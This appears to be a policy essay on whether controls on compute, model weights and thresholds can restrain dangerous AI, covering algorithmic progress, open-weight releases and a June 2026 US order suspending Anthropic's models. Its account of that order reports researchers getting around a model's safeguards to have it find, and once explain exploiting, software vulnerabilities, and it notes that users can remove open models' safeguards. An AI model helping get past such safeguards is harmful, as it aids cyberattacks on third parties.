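*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likens downloadable models to encryption software, which governments struggled to contain, rather than to centrifuges. It concludes that governments should control hardware instead. That is reasonable for models that nobody has trained yet, but it helps little with models already in circulation, because many of them can run on a few ordinary chips.

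### How fast training gets cheaper

Even a government with perfect control over large data centres would face the problem that reaching a given level of ability takes less computing each year, as researchers find better algorithms and better data. If a model with some worrying ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and the requirement falls threefold a year, it will take about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP after four, an 81-fold reduction.

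If Nvidia's H200 runs at 40 per cent of its top speed, a reasonable assumption for training, a company needs about 32,000 of them to perform 10^26 operations in three months and about 400 to perform 1.2 × 10^24. The American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres applies only above roughly 760 H200s, so the later, smaller training run would fit under the limit.

Threefold a year is a fairly cautious rate. Tadepalli, writing in October 2026, uses an earlier estimate that the requirement halves every 8.4 months, or falls about 2.7-fold a year. In four years that would bring 10^26 down to 1.9 × 10^24. The halving time could be anywhere from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which would put the requirement after four years between 6 × 10^22 and 10^25.

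Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold, the requirement after four years would be 10^22 FLOP, which one H200 could supply in less than ten months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. It counts only the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, so it describes what the most efficient followers can do.

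In the 1990s, the computer speed at which the United States required a licence doubled about every 15 months, rising about ninefold in four years. Those increases followed improvements in the computers on the market. At a halving time of 8.4 months, the computing needed for a fixed AI ability falls by a factor of about 50 in four years. AI chips are improving too, so officials who control them have to contend with both faster chips and falling computing requirements.

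The price of using a model is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold each year. More efficient algorithms accounted for about a factor of three a year, while cheaper hardware and competition accounted for the rest.

Small groups may gain less from this progress than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The transformer was about six times as efficient in a tiny training run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If that trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. Some of the measured progress may therefore be available only to developers who already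 have a lot of computing power.

This is a good reason to doubt that a tenfold annual fall will continue until a single chip is enough. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the larger figure depends on extending the trend by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI thinks that much of the progress came from better data instead. A small group could benefit from better data, especially if it can use a stronger model to generate it.

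### Delay and denial

These rates give a rough idea of how long compute controls could delay someone. A group limited to 10^23 FLOP would have to wait for a requirement of 10^26 FLOP to fall by a factor of a thousand, or about ten halvings. That would take seven years if the requirement halved every 8.4 months, or three years if it fell tenfold a year.

A rival state with a fifth of the leader's computing would wait only about a year and a half. The same control therefore delays a small group much longer than it delays a large state, as long as both have to train their own models.

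Neither delay prevents access permanently. In seven years a fixed AI ability may come within the group's reach without any effort by the group, whereas a newcomer without fissile material will be no closer to having any. Delay can still be very useful if governments use the time to improve their defences. But they need to know roughly how much time they have, and Tadepalli notes that estimates of the rate differ by an order of magnitude.

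A stricter regime might slow the fall in training costs. Barnett describes one in which states ban training above a set amount of computing, move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and let rivals verify compliance. The states would also have to restrict research that makes training more efficient, or the regime would probably hold for no more than a few months. Inspectors might regularly interview researchers about their work. No government has adopted anything like this, and it would require far more trust between the United States and China than the sale of chips does.

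### Copies, distillation and downloads

A small group has little reason to wait seven years if someone else will train the model for it. Developers often train a new model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives an early example in which the new model kept 97 per cent of the original's performance and took about 3 per cent as much computing to train. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a distilled model may stay below a legal threshold even if its abilities are similar to those of a model above the threshold.

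Downloading a model is easier still. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index of ability. The gap is larger in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The article adds that users can remove the models' safeguards.

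Capable AI models can run on modest hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. The largest open-weight models need several data-centre chips, but users can rent those by the hour.

So a small group may have to wait months rather than years for a given ability. This holds only while companies with plenty of chips keep releasing their models, and a general index is an uncertain guide to how much a model would help with weapons. But the group's own lack of computing hardly matters. Compute controls can affect the group mainly by slowing down the companies that release models. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, American chip controls may slow their developers somewhat, but the group would be held back more if those developers stopped releasing their best models.

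Nobody can recall a model after its release. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse. Those five include the release of a dangerous model and the discovery of cheaper ways to train one, and none of them is about hardware.

That does not settle whether governments should restrict open-weight models now. Such models let outside researchers study AI and users avoid depending on a few companies. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, judged that the benefits of the most advanced open models probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change with later models. Ball was right to tie this judgement to particular models. Wrongly allowing an open model would be much harder to correct than wrongly restricting one.

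### What the thresholds in current law do

Several laws use the amount of computing that went into training to decide which models need extra attention.

| Law | Threshold (operations) | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government on training and safety tests | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| US export rule of January 2025 | 10^26, closed models only | A licence to export the model's parameters | Never enforced; mostly repealed in November 2026 |
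| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and protection against theft | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California | 10^26 | Published safety information and incident reports, with more duties for large companies | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | 10^26 | Disclosure and incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The export rule was the first to put the parameters of the most advanced closed models under export control, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). The other laws in the table do not restrict who may train or obtain a model. Regulators use them to identify which developers to question. They work best on companies that intend to comply, since a secret weapons programme would not submit a notification.

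Belfield explains that lawmakers would prefer to regulate dangerous abilities, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Lawmakers chose computing as an indirect measure because developers know before training how much they plan to use. A threshold also spares the great majority of companies, which never come near it.

Critics doubt that the measure will remain useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Developers can improve a model after its main training run, or let it work longer on each question. Ball reports that many thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, even though these models were among the most capable of their time. He would rather regulate the companies that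 build leading models than the models themselves.

Over time, a fixed threshold covers too many ordinary models and misses more dangerous ones. As training runs grow, more ordinary models exceed it, including those of smaller companies. But the computing needed for a given ability also falls. At a halving time of 8.4 months, a dangerous ability that once took 10^26 operations would fall below even the European threshold in a little over two years. Regulators cannot raise the threshold to spare smaller companies and also lower it to catch older abilities. The European law partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

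### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States tried controlling a model directly. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version, including foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

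The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. It said the letter cited national security without giving details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The concern was cyberattacks, not nuclear or biological weapons.

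Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is correct, the order withheld a capability that foreigners could download elsewhere. The supercomputer controls had faced the same problem of foreign availability.

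On 26 June the government allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

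The order's legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department relied on its power over emerging technologies and on a rule against helping foreign military intelligence. That rule names particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The department had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

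The order removed a product from users around the world within hours, whereas a licensing rule for chips takes months to write and does nothing about chips already sold. But the order also cut off Americans, whom it was not meant to affect. It worked only because Anthropic still held the model. If the company had published the parameters on 9 June, the government could have ordered it to stop distributing them, but could not have retrieved the copies.

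### Refusing requests and guarding materials

The supercomputer comparison does not hold here. A Cray user had to own the machine or have access to it, in person or over a network, but inspectors could not tell from its logs what problem a program was solving.

A company that serves a model from its own computers has much more control than those inspectors did. It can see what users ask, refuse to answer, close an account and tighten the safeguards the same day. It can do none of this once someone has downloaded the model. Whether AI is easier or far harder to control than a supercomputer therefore depends on who holds the parameters rather than on how many chips they have.

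Hendrycks and colleagues compare screening by AI companies to the checks that suppliers of synthetic DNA make before filling an order. Both let a supplier refuse a dangerous request while serving ordinary customers, which a limit on chips cannot do. But Anthropic says probably no developer can make a model's safeguards completely reliable. It deliberately blocks some requests that are likely to be harmless, because a wider margin makes it harder for an attacker to get a dangerous request through. A state can also avoid screening altogether by running its own model.

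For rival great powers, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence rather than on withholding anything. They expect each state to hold back from seeking dominance through AI because the others could sabotage the attempt, by cyberattack or if necessary by striking its data centres. The threat is credible only if rivals can find the project, which is easier while training fills very large buildings. Deterrence would do little to stop a weapons laboratory from using an existing model to analyse experiments or design parts. Such work needs few chips compared with a leading training run, and China's weapons laboratories can obtain those despite the controls.

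Controls on materials do not weaken as AI training gets cheaper, because a state seeking its first nuclear weapon still needs fissile material even if it has the best model. Limits on computing can at best supplement those controls. They could slow such a state only if it lacked both a good downloaded model and the few chips needed to run it.

Limits on AI are more attractive for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because biological weapons do not depend on a single scarce material. But the small groups that cause most concern do not need to train a model, so limits on large-scale computing affect them only by constraining the companies that do. Governments therefore have to rely more on which models those companies release, which requests they block, and whether DNA suppliers screen orders.
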